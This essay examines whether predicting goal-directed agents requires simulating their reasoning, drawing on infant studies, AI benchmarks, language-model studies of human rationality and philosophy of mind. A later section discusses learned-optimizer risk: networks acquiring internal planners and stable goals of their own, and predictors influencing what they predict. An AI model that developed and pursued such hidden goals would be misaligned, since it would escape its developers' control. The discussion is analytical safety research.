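In another version, a fifth of the agents faced a large penalty for moving, so they usually went to the nearest object. If an agent had made a long trip to a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to that object again from anywhere in the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would usually take a nearby one next time. Ten-month-olds seem to make a similar inference when an agent works harder for one goal than for another.

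ToMnet is the clearest case of a network that learned something like the efficiency principle from behavior alone. But it learned from perfectly efficient agents, and the new agents in the test came from the same population. Six-month-olds, by contrast, expected efficient action from an animated sphere unlike anything they were likely to have seen at home. ToMnet also avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it only has to predict an agent's behavior and never has to separate what the agent wants from how well it plans.

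Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested ToMnet on agents that could be wrong about the world because they saw only a small area around themselves, and objects sometimes changed places outside it. ToMnet's input included the whole grid, yet it learned to predict that an agent that had missed a change would at first act as if nothing had changed. Studies of where toddlers look before an agent acts have not reliably found this ability. However, ToMnet was trained on agents with the same limited view, so its success does not show that it had a general concept of belief.

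### Infant experiments for machines

ToMnet's test scenes closely resembled the ones it was trained on. In 2021, two groups published harder tests based on infant experiments. AGENT, by Tianmin Shu and colleagues, tests whether a model can predict that agents pursue particular objects and move to them efficiently. Shu and colleagues checked the tests against adults' judgments. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, also includes agents that act inefficiently, scenes with more than one agent, and obstacles that an agent can remove with a key.

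In BIB, simple shapes move around a grid, seen from above. The network watches eight introductory trials and then a test event that is either expected or unexpected. The researchers used the network's largest prediction error during the event in place of looking time. They counted the network as correct if this error was larger for the unexpected event than for the expected one, so guessing would score 50%.

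The 28,000 training episodes show only expected behavior, and they teach the skills needed for the test separately. In some episodes, an agent walks around walls to a single object. In others, it chooses between two objects right beside it. The test scenes combine these skills, for example by putting the preferred object on the far side of the grid. The researchers trained three networks modeled on ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's next action, and the third predicted the next video frame. The frame predictor and one of the action predictors used a recurrent memory, which processes events in order.

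| What the network should predict | Action network | Action network, recurrent | Video network, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to its preferred object in a new place | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| A new agent need not share the first agent's preference | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| The agent takes the efficient path, not a wasteful one of equal duration | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Waste is unexpected only from an agent that has been efficient | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
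| The agent ignores the key when there is no barrier | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| The agent ignores the key when the barrier blocks nothing | 55.2% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The agent fetches the key only when the barrier blocks the object | 47.1% | 56.8% | 62.9% |

All three networks predicted efficient paths almost perfectly, but the recurrent ones made nearly the same prediction for agents that had just taken pointless detours. None of the training tasks included an inefficient agent, so the networks had no examples of inefficiency to learn from.

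The other errors suggest that the networks relied on simple rules. In about 70% of trials on the first task, the recurrent networks predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whichever one it had chosen before. The action network without recurrence did worse than chance because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place. Twelve-month-olds made this mistake with their early looks in some of Ganglmayer's experiments, although younger infants in Woodward's looking-time test did not. The high scores in scenes without a barrier came from predicting that the agent would head straight for the object, which fails when the agent needs the key. A similar rule, such as predicting that the agent will move toward the nearest object and go around walls, could also explain much of the success with efficient paths without any estimate of what the agent wants.

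Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave the benchmark to both 11-month-olds and neural networks in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*. They report that infants expected agents to act toward objects rather than places and, by default, to move efficiently toward their goals. The networks did not reproduce this pattern. AAU, an association of American research universities, goes further in its account of the study, saying that the models showed no evidence of understanding the motives behind actions.

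That description is fair for the failures on preferences, but less so for the results on efficiency. BIB counts a network as wrong if it predicts efficient action from an agent that has acted wastefully, because control groups in infant studies usually show no looking preference. But Liu and Spelke's six-month-olds, after watching an agent make pointless jumps, expected it to act efficiently once a new barrier fell in its way. If infants also expect efficiency by default, this part of the benchmark may penalize networks for making the same prediction as infants.

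In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold found that a video transformer, a network that can relate any part of a video to any other, matched infants more closely than the earlier recurrent networks but still had a systematic weakness. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) proposes inverse planning instead. All of these networks are small by current standards, so we can infer little from their results about recent models that learn from huge collections of text and images. o3 is more relevant, and its judgments of the gem puzzles moved in the wrong direction when the keys became reusable.

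### Predicting gambles

Language models learn about people mainly by predicting the next word in text. Much of that text describes what people did, and much of it explains what a sensible person would do. A model could therefore confuse the two.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this with gambles in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The expected value of an option is the average amount it pays, which is $5 for the first option and $6 for the second. Someone who always maximized expected value would take the gamble, but many people would prefer the certain $5. The researchers asked five language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 such problems from the choices13k dataset, each answered by at least 15 people.

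They also reversed the task, using an experiment that Alan Jern and colleagues published in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices between groups of candies and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular candy. Choosing that candy over two others together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is offered. Another version used electric shocks, where choosing one shock over two gives little evidence about which shock the person minds least. The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

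| Model | Predicted choices and expected value | Predicted and actual choices | Inferences and people's inferences, candies | Inferences and people's inferences, shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

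People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. GPT-4o therefore greatly overestimated how reliably people maximize their winnings. Its predictions implied too high a β in the softmax rule, as if people almost never chose the worse option. Oddly, when the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, it predicted less rational ones, which were closer to what people had chosen.

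The contrast between 0.94 and 0.48 is somewhat exaggerated because each model gave a single answer per problem, and single answers, unlike the human proportions, can match an all-or-nothing rule perfectly. But when the researchers asked the models to estimate what share of people would choose each option, the correlation with expected value fell only slightly.

The language models were much better at inferring preferences, because people also assume that others are more rational than they are. In Jern's experiment, models of rational choice correlated at 0.98 with people's rankings of the candy choices. With the shocks, where people departed further from the rational models, GPT-4o's rankings correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the best rational model's (0.74). The language models therefore seem to assume about people what people assume about each other, and both would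 overestimate how often a man takes the new footpath home.

The same may be true of the efficiency principle. An observer can use it to infer goals well from finished actions even if people often act inefficiently, because most mistakes still point roughly toward the goal. The principle is less reliable for forecasting exactly what a person will do. All five models date from the first half of 2024, and the field has changed since.

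### What alignment training changes

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which only continues text. In the second, called alignment training, the model learns from example answers and people's ratings of its answers. Raters tend to reward responses that are fair, cooperative and sensible, so this stage might teach the model how people think they should behave.

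*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned versions on predicting 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product whose quality only she can see, and the buyer gradually learns whether to trust her. The researchers gave each model the history of the game and, without asking it to explain or reason, read off the probabilities it assigned to the player's possible next decisions.

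| Decisions | Base model predicted people better | Aligned model predicted people better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may mislead | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma | 81 | 13 |

Base models won about five times as often as aligned models whether both received plain text or the chat format designed for aligned models, so the question format does not explain the difference. The researchers left out pairs in which both models predicted poorly or gave little probability to the allowed answers. This left only 235 of the 480 comparisons possible with 120 pairs and four kinds of game. The table counts wins but does not show how large they were.

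Aligned models predicted people's choices better than base models when there was no history to follow. They gave the better prediction about four times as often on games that people play only once and about twice as often on lotteries, and they also did better in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts predictions toward what people ought to do, which helps when people behave roughly as theory recommends and hurts when they retaliate, return favors or adapt to an opponent.

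Someone who rejects an insultingly low offer loses money, but rejecting it may be the most efficient way to punish the other player. A predictor that assumes she wants only money will predict her choice incorrectly, even if it is right to assume that she acts efficiently. Shapira's results therefore don't show whether aligned models overestimate people's rationality or misjudge their goals.

The lottery result also makes it unlikely that alignment alone explains why GPT-4o overestimated people's rationality. Alignment improved the prediction of lottery choices in Shapira's test, where the models did not reason first. When Liu, Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for immediate answers, the correlation between its answers and expected value was only 0.28, compared with 0.94 after step-by-step reasoning. A model that reasons in steps can calculate the expected value, and it then seems to predict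 that people will choose as if they had calculated it too.

### Stronger models and ordinary people

If calculation makes a model think less like people, models that reason better might resemble people less. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this using 121 two-player board games, mostly new variations on tic-tac-toe. Without playing the games, more than 450 people judged either how likely each side was to win or how much fun the game would be. The researchers compared the answers with each other and, for the 78 games where they could estimate it, with the outcome under the best possible play.

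The judgments of successive OpenAI models moved closer to the best-play outcomes. The share of variation in those outcomes that the judgments explained (R²) was 0.38 for GPT-4 reasoning step by step, 0.50 for o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5, compared with 0.62 for people's judgments. The models' fit to people's judgments also rose up to o3 but fell with GPT-5, which was more accurate than people.

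The researchers had asked the models how the games would turn out, not what people would say, so their disagreement with people isn't a failure of prediction. A model that gives the right answer will necessarily disagree with people who are wrong. More important, Collins and colleagues found it harder to get GPT-5 to imitate a novice than to get o3 to play closer to the optimum. The decline was also observed only between two models from one company.

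Other evidence suggests that greater capability doesn't make models more rational in every respect. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on classic questions that people tend to answer irrationally. For example, people who have just received $1,000 usually prefer a certain extra $500 to a coin flip for $1,000, but people who have received $2,000 usually prefer a coin flip that might lose $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. The possible final amounts are the same in both cases, so a consistent person would make the same choice each time.

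On preference questions like these, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus answered four of six as most people do, while the older Claude 2 answered only one that way. On questions about probability and evidence, the larger models were more rational, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Bini and colleagues suspect that alignment training makes the preference answers more human and that larger training sets make the probability answers more rational, but they did not test this. These models are also old, and the researchers recorded the models' own answers rather than their predictions about people.

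The most recent comparison, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), also concerns the models' own choices. It tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a more expensive product. According to the theory being tested, a shopper who sees a jar of jam as a treat pays more attention to its quality, and one who sees it as a staple pays more attention to its price. The researchers therefore described the same purchase in different ways, for example as a reward or an ordinary necessity.

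Like people, every model chose the expensive product more often when the description suggested a treat. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose it. The researchers then varied prices and quality to see whether the description had changed how much weight each received, using ten models and five kinds of description. The theory predicts that the models become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and description. In 12%, both sensitivities changed in the wrong direction, and in the remaining 62%, only one did. Random changes would produce about 25%, 25% and 50%.

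The models made a human-like choice without the shift in attention thought to cause it in people. Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people decide by different mechanisms. However, they compared the models with earlier findings and a theory, and did not test people on the same 140,000 trials. If the theory is wrong about people, the mismatch is weaker evidence that models and people decide differently.

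### Teaching a model about imperfect people

Researchers can try to correct a model's assumptions by describing how people depart from rationality. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and asked them to act as the court. Without further instructions, large models updated their estimates of the defendant's guilt roughly as Bayes' rule requires, with some predictable deviations.

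The researchers then described other ways to update, such as moving only part of the way from the old belief to the one Bayes' rule recommends. Large models could follow these rules from a description, while small models needed extra training. The models can therefore make predictions without assuming rationality, because the user can replace that assumption. The experiment shows that models can imitate a particular kind of imperfect reasoner, but it doesn't show that they can identify which kind a given person is.

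The other approach is to train a model on what people did. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this with Centaur, which they published in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on records of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama did and, in nearly all the experiments, better than specialized cognitive models. It also did well on some kinds of task it had not been trained on.

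Critics replied that good predictions do not make Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the question in some tasks with an instruction to choose option A, and Centaur often kept giving answers that fit the original question. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in its training records rather than on understanding the task.

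Repetition may explain some of Centaur's success too. The records include each person's earlier choices, and people often repeat themselves, so a predictor can do well by continuing the pattern. This method of learned regularities works well for habits. Centaur also succeeds on new tasks, so repetition is not the whole explanation. Its critics' tests are fair, but a specialized cognitive model would also fail on a task it was not built for.

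### What a prediction score can show about the method

Two models can predict behavior equally well but work in different ways. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it, and explaining why the person made it. In Wang's example, risky choices might fit a model because people weigh expected value, dislike losses, attend to some outcomes more than others, or choose with some randomness. A system that predicts a choice correctly and writes a convincing reason for it may have identified none of these causes. Wang is concerned with explaining people's decisions, but the same problem arises in explaining how a network reached its prediction.

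BIB's networks predicted that the agent would go to the closer object regardless of its preference, which shows that they were not using its earlier choices to infer its goal. Their near-perfect scores on efficient paths are harder to interpret, because they could come from planning or from a rule about walls. A researcher could test this by flooding some squares so that the shortest path takes more effort than a longer, dry one. A network that calculates effort should predict the dry path, provided that it has learned elsewhere how much effort wading takes. A network that has learned only that agents head for objects and avoid walls should predict that the agent will wade.

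Even success on this test would not prove that the network plans. It might have learned many rules that together cover flooded squares, walls and locked doors, and a larger training set gives it more chances to learn them. This explanation becomes less plausible with each new kind of scene the network handles, as long as its training data contained nothing similar. Outsiders usually cannot check this for language models, because developers rarely publish the full training data.

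Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it plans, either. Collins and colleagues examined the written steps of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, and found that it sometimes simulated play but more often relied on analogies or tried to calculate the outcome. But as Wang notes, such text may leave out factors that shaped the answer, and models sometimes reach an answer before they write most of their reasoning. A stronger test would change the network's internal states directly and check whether its predictions about the agent change as they would if it were planning.

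## Whether predicting from goals means running the agent's reasoning

An observer who expects the ball to take the straight path has solved a problem that the ball would also have to solve if it could think. Philosophers disagree about whether she has repeated the ball's reasoning. Most of their arguments are about people predicting other people, but the answer also affects what we should expect to find inside a neural network trained to predict agents. If predicting a planner requires planning the way the planner does, an accurate predictor might contain something that pursues goals.

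### Assuming that the agent is rational

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the intentional stance with a chess-playing computer. An opponent who knows its program could predict the next move by following the instructions (the design stance), and one who knows its circuits could in principle trace the current through them (the physical stance). The best chess programs were already too complex for either method, so an opponent did better to assume that the computer would make the most rational move and work out that move himself. This required considering the computer's goals, the rules and the position, and the information the computer had, including any misinformation.

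Gergely and Csibra's theory uses the same goals and constraints but leaves out the information. Like theirs, Dennett's method works for agents that are nothing like the observer. He imagines a planet whose inhabitants neither run nor eat as we do. If natural selection shaped them, an observer can estimate what they need and what it would make sense for them to do. Similarly, anyone who sees a mouse with a cat at one hole and cheese at another can predict which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes.

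The prediction can fail because the opponent is wrong about the computer's goals or information, because several moves are equally good, or because the program has a flaw. It can also fail because he plays worse than the computer and can't find the move it will make. His own skill at chess therefore limits his predictions, as we would expect if he were using his own decision-making to produce them.

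### Mistakes that people expect

The philosopher Stephen Stich thinks Dennett is wrong about how people treat irrational behavior. According to Dennett, when someone does something odd, we first suppose that he lacked some information or wanted something else, and only then question his rationality. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), Stich gives the example of a neighborhood boy who runs a lemonade stand and gives customers two cents too little change. Few customers would wonder whether the boy believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat them. They would assume he is not yet very good at arithmetic.

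Stich also rejects Dennett's appeal to evolution. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything similar will have many false beliefs about food, but it may live longer than an animal that tests each food. Natural selection favors useful beliefs, which need not be true or rational.

Dennett can reply that people start by assuming rationality and adjust, as a chess player lowers his opinion of a program once he has seen its flaws. This explains how observers learn about a particular agent's weaknesses, but not why a customer so readily believes that a boy she has never met made a mistake.

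But observers don't accept every mistake. Stich imagines a factory worker, Otto, who has memorized the rule that he must order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. If he said that he saw the light and remembered the rule, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation, nobody would believe him. We would look for a hidden motive. Stich's explanation, which he takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that we ascribe beliefs by putting ourselves in other people's shoes. We know that we make mistakes, so we readily accept errors that we can imagine making, and otherwise look for another explanation.

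Stich's objection to Dennett is therefore also weak evidence for decision simulation. It is weak because people have seen many children get sums wrong and have probably never met anyone like Otto, so an observer who relied only on learned regularities would react to the two cases as people do.

### Using one's own decision-making

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed simulation theories in 1986, and Alvin Goldman defended one in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates decision simulation with a chess player who decides what she would do in her opponent's place. According to the main rival, the theory-theory, people rely on general knowledge about how minds work, which they may be unable to state.

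Gordon and Goldman disagree about what happens after the decision. Goldman holds that the player recognizes her pretend decision as a decision and then attributes it to her opponent. Gordon doubts that people inspect their own minds like this. He compares the player to an actor in a role. While she pretends, "I" already refers to the opponent, so she doesn't need to transfer the decision. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* objects that this describes only what the player imagines. To predict anything, she still needs a belief about her opponent.

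Predicting what someone will do may also not require working through their whole decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often don't predict a single action, but find some actions unsurprising for a given person and others very surprising. They could form these expectations by imagining which options would attract them in that person's position. Infants' looking times are also relative, comparing how long they look at one action with how long they look at another.

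One attempt to test decision simulation used coffee mugs. Mug owners demand much more money for a mug than non-owners think it is worth, and people who don't yet have one underestimate the price they will later ask. In 1995, Shaun Nichols, Stich and Alan Leslie argued that this counts against simulation, because people should forecast the price correctly if they use the same decision-making that will later set it. Simulation theorists reply that the decision-making is given the wrong input, because people find it hard to imagine owning a mug. Other studies show that people are bad at imagining themselves in different circumstances. But a simulation theorist could explain any wrong prediction this way, so the reply is only convincing if researchers can separately measure how well people imagine the situation.

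Simulation has better support in the recognition of emotions. *Simulation Theory* describes patients whose brain damage has reduced their ability to feel one emotion, either fear, disgust or anger. They also have trouble recognizing that emotion in other people's faces, although they still understand what it is. But recognizing disgust in a face is a different task from predicting how someone will get around a wall.

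### The same subject or the same mechanism

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an observer runs the same mental mechanism as the person she is predicting. Only experiments can show whether this is true. The second is that she has to think about the same subject matter. For example, to predict what a banker will conclude from a rise in interest rates, she has to think about interest rates. She may also know that people generally act on their beliefs and desires, but to find out what follows from the banker's beliefs, she has to think them through.

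In *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, Heal (2009, first published 1998) calls thinking about the same subject matter as another person "co-cognition" and running the same mechanism "off-line simulation". She holds that establishing that understanding others involves co-cognition does not require experiments. The chess example makes this plausible, because a player predicting the computer's move looks at the board, not at the computer.

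Heal prefers co-cognition partly because she thinks the claim about mechanisms may have no real rival. Suppose a woman could unhook her heart, feed it the signals it would receive after three flights of stairs, and observe a rate of 120 beats per minute. She could predict how other people's hearts would respond this way. But each feature of her heart would function like a statement in a theory of hearts, because changing it would alter a whole group of predictions together. By the philosopher Martin Davies's influential definition, she would then have tacit knowledge of such a theory. Simulating a mind with a similar mind would likewise be a way of having a theory of minds.

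Dennett had raised a related worry in 1987. If someone imagines being a suspension bridge in the wind, her conclusions can only be as good as her knowledge of bridges, and Dennett asked why imagining being another person should be different. Goldman answered that knowledge drives some simulations while a process drives others. Imagining a bridge depends on knowledge because nothing in a person works like a bridge. But a person's decision-making is like other people's, so if she gives it the right input, it should produce the right answer without a theory. This is a good answer for human targets, but it does not help with a moving ball, because the observer has no reason to think that the ball makes decisions as she does.

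Nichols and Stich (1998) also dispute Heal's own claim. In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, they imagine Jack, an atheist, who hears about the religious beliefs of a woman named Pam, some of which use words that mean nothing to him. At first he can't tell what she will conclude about a friend's spiritual state. Once he hears more of her beliefs, including some that connect the strange words with one another, he can work it out. He still doesn't know what the words mean, so he has predicted her thought without understanding its subject.

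Heal replied that Jack at least shares the logical form of Pam's thoughts. Nichols and Stich answered that if sharing logical form is enough, Heal's claim is true but nobody has ever denied it. Even this modest version is informative about the barrier scene, because to predict the straight path, the observer has to think about the barrier, the space and the large ball, whether or not the small ball thinks about anything.

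### Does assuming rationality amount to simulation?

These positions suggest an argument that Dennett's method is really a form of simulation. It has three premises:

- To predict an agent by assuming that it is rational, an observer has to work out what it would be rational for the agent to do.
- She works this out with her own reasoning.
- Using one's own reasoning to find out what an agent will do is simulating the agent.

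The chess player seems to fit this description, since he looks for the computer's best move as he would if he were playing its side.

Observers can sometimes predict an action without working out what is rational. In chess, someone who has memorized the standard openings can predict a reply without knowing why it is good, and someone with a stronger chess program can use that instead. But in a position that nobody has seen before, the observer or her program has to find the best move. The premise that someone or something must work out the rational action therefore holds for new situations, which are where we can tell whether an observer is reasoning from goals or relying on learned regularities.

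The observer trivially uses her own reasoning, but so does an engineer who calculates how a bridge will move in the wind, and the engineer isn't simulating the bridge's decisions. The argument depends on the stronger claim that the observer uses the process by which she makes her own choices. The hiker who watches the goose might do this by pretending to have wings, or she might compare the lengths of the routes on a map, as she could for a drifting log. Assuming that the goose is efficient does not commit her to either method.

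Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "simulating" means:

- Motor simulation does not follow. Finding a chess move requires no motor program, and people born without arms can work out where a hand is going.
- Decision simulation follows only if the observer uses the process by which she makes her own choices. The best sign of this would be her own quirks in her predictions. Someone who is afraid of heights, for example, might expect the ball to avoid a high jump that is the cheapest route.
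- Planning on another's behalf does follow, but the teleological stance already includes it.

The argument therefore proves that an observer can predict an efficient action in a new situation only if she, or something she relies on, has found that action, but not that she found it the way the agent did.

### Where the ball ends up, how it gets there and how it errs

Sometimes she doesn't have to find the action. When the barrier stands between the two balls, she could predict the outcome, the path or the errors, and each prediction requires something different.

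| Prediction about the ball | What the observer needs to know | Does the ball's own method matter? | Equivalent in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: it will reach the large ball | That some route exists and that the ball is good at finding routes | No | Who will win |
| Path: it will jump just over the barrier | The cheapest route, found by any method | Only if it leads the ball to another route | The best move |
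| Errors: it will stop short twice and then clip the top | Where the ball's method goes wrong | Yes | The blunder |

Chess ratings predict outcomes without anyone looking at a board. Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is her rating minus her opponent's and a draw counts as half a point. A player rated 400 points above her opponent has an expected score of 0.91. A beginner can therefore be almost sure that a grandmaster will beat him, even though he can't predict the grandmaster's moves. Dennett mentions the beginner's weakness at chess as an obstacle to predicting moves, but it is also the reason he can be so confident about the result.

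The observer has to find the path to predict it, but she can use any method that works. She could search forward from the small ball, work backwards from the large one as Baker's model does, or stretch a string over the barrier and pull it tight. All three methods find the same shortest route, and none has to resemble what happens inside the ball. Dennett makes a similar point in an example that Stich describes. Two robots act just like a woman named Mary, but only one, Ruth, runs the same program as Mary. The other, Sally, gets the same results by a different computation. Mary's beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three equally well, but Sally's delays and mistakes may not match Mary's.

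The agent's method matters when predicting errors. Suppose a teacher asks a pupil to subtract 78 from 305. If she knows only that he wants the right answer, she will predict 227. But if she also knows that he takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, she will predict 373, which she can work out by carrying out his faulty procedure herself.

This differs from decision simulation, in which she would solve his problem herself and get 227. Decision simulation predicts mistakes only if the observer would make them too. The customer at the lemonade stand can presumably give correct change, so she must expect the boy to make mistakes at least partly because of what she knows about children.

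Even predicting errors doesn't always require reproducing the agent's reasoning. A teacher who has marked hundreds of tests may just remember that pupils often write 373. The softmax rule predicts how often an agent makes serious mistakes without modeling what causes them. However, models of short-sighted planning predict better when an agent's own actions make its goal unreachable.

### What training rewards

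Records of behavior, such as text written by people, include the ends of journeys, the steps along the way and the wrong turns. Training a neural network on these records rewards it for predicting all three, whatever method it uses.

In particular, training rewards the network for expecting people's mistakes. Suppose a chess position has two plausible moves and people choose the better one 60% of the time. Training usually penalizes a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the move a player made. A network that gives the better move a probability of 99% will have an average penalty of 1.85, while one that gives it 60% will have a penalty of only 0.67. A network that plans perfectly will therefore predict people poorly unless another part of it corrects for their errors.

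McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They trained a series of networks called Maia on online games between people, one for each skill level. The networks did not search through future positions. Each predicted about half of people's moves, more than strong chess programs did, and was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on. A network can therefore learn which mistakes players of a given strength tend to make, but these results don't show whether it predicts them by planning badly, as a weak player does, or by recognizing positions in which weak players go wrong. Language models seem to have learned less about people's mistakes, since they can overestimate how rationally people choose.

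### Learned optimizers

Some AI researchers worry that a network might learn to predict agents well by becoming an agent itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an optimizer, which is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective the system itself represents. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that reduce the error. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer.

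The definition depends on what happens inside a system, so useful behavior is not enough to meet it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so. Similarly, a network that takes the shortest path in every maze might have memorized many rules about walls instead of searching for a path.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people could make learned optimizers more likely. People often act as optimizers, so a system that reasons about people probably has to reason about optimization. It could then reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization.

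The first step is that predicting people requires predicting the results of their planning. This is true for predicting their paths and many of their errors, but not for predicting outcomes. The next step is that training will produce a planner to make these predictions. A short planning procedure can replace a long list of rules and still work when a wall moves, so training that favors compact solutions might find one. But a large network has room for many rules, and planning takes a lot of computation when the network has to repeat it for every possible goal, as in inverse planning. The final step is that a network with a planner will use it to pursue an objective of its own.

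The last step is the weakest, because a network could contain a routine that takes any goal and any situation and returns a good plan. To predict a ball whose goal is to reach another ball, the network would give the routine that goal, and to predict a chess player, it would give the routine the goal of checkmate. Navigation software similarly has no destination of its own but finds a route to whichever one the user enters.

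Such a routine meets the definition of an optimizer, because it searches for plans that score well on a goal it represents. The network as a whole need not be an optimizer, since it uses the plans to assign probabilities and does not choose its predictions for their effect on the world. It is therefore plausible that accurate prediction produces a learned optimizer in the sense that the network contains a search procedure, but the argument falls well short of showing that the network has a stable goal.

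The simplest of several replies to this is that the distinction may not matter once people act on the predictions. If someone connects a language model to a computer and carries out whatever the model writes, a prediction of what a ruthless agent would do becomes a ruthless action. This is a serious point, but the goal then comes from the text the model is continuing, and a different text would lead to a different goal, so the danger depends on which agent the model is predicting.

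Another reply is that after a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by rewarding it for completing tasks. If the model already contains a planning routine, the easiest change may be to give that routine the same goal every time. An argument about pure predictors can't rule this out, so it offers little reassurance about systems trained to act.

A predictor could also gain by influencing what it predicts, for example by making people's behavior more uniform. Ordinary training on text doesn't reward this, because the text already exists when the network predicts it. The concern applies more to systems that keep learning from the consequences of their own predictions.

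We can't tell from behavior alone which of these descriptions fits a network. In a LessWrong discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, one participant accepts Dennett's stance as an account of what people mean by agency but denies that it can support arguments about the risks of AI. A system that has behaved as if it had a goal in the situations people have observed may not do so in very different ones. To predict what it will do there, the participant wants other evidence, such as how the system works inside.

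### Looking for plans inside networks

Researchers have begun to collect such evidence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines this network with a separate search through future positions, which the researchers switched off. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they looked for signs that the network represented the move it would make after its opponent's reply.

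They found three such signs. Changing the network's internal values for the square where the later move would end had an unusually large effect on its choice of the first move. Some parts of the network passed information from that square back to the square of the first move. A simple program that read the internal values could identify the later move 92% of the time. This last result shows only that the network contains the information, but the effect of changing the internal values shows that the network uses it.

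Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reporting that Leela's network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. Both depend strongly on the position. Considering more than one line is closer to search as Hubinger defines it than following a single line would be, but it doesn't show whether the network compares the lines by a score.

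Other evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in planner. They could read from its internal values where it was going to move and push boxes. When they altered these values, the network's moves changed to match. It also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving, as expected of a planner. Its procedure resembled a search from both the boxes and the marked squares.

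These networks plan their own moves, and the goal of the game is always the same. Their results therefore don't show that a network trained to predict others will plan, or that it can switch between goals. Looking for plans inside Maia would be a better test. If Maia represented a weak player's short-sighted plan before predicting the player's blunder, this would be good evidence that it reproduces part of the player's reasoning.

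Language models are closer to this case, because they learn first by predicting what people write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it represented two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit", and it then wrote a line that led to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the representation of "green" instead, the line ended in "green".

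The model had therefore chosen an ending and written toward it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method captures only part of what happens inside the model. In the other poems, the method may have missed a plan, or the model may not have made one.

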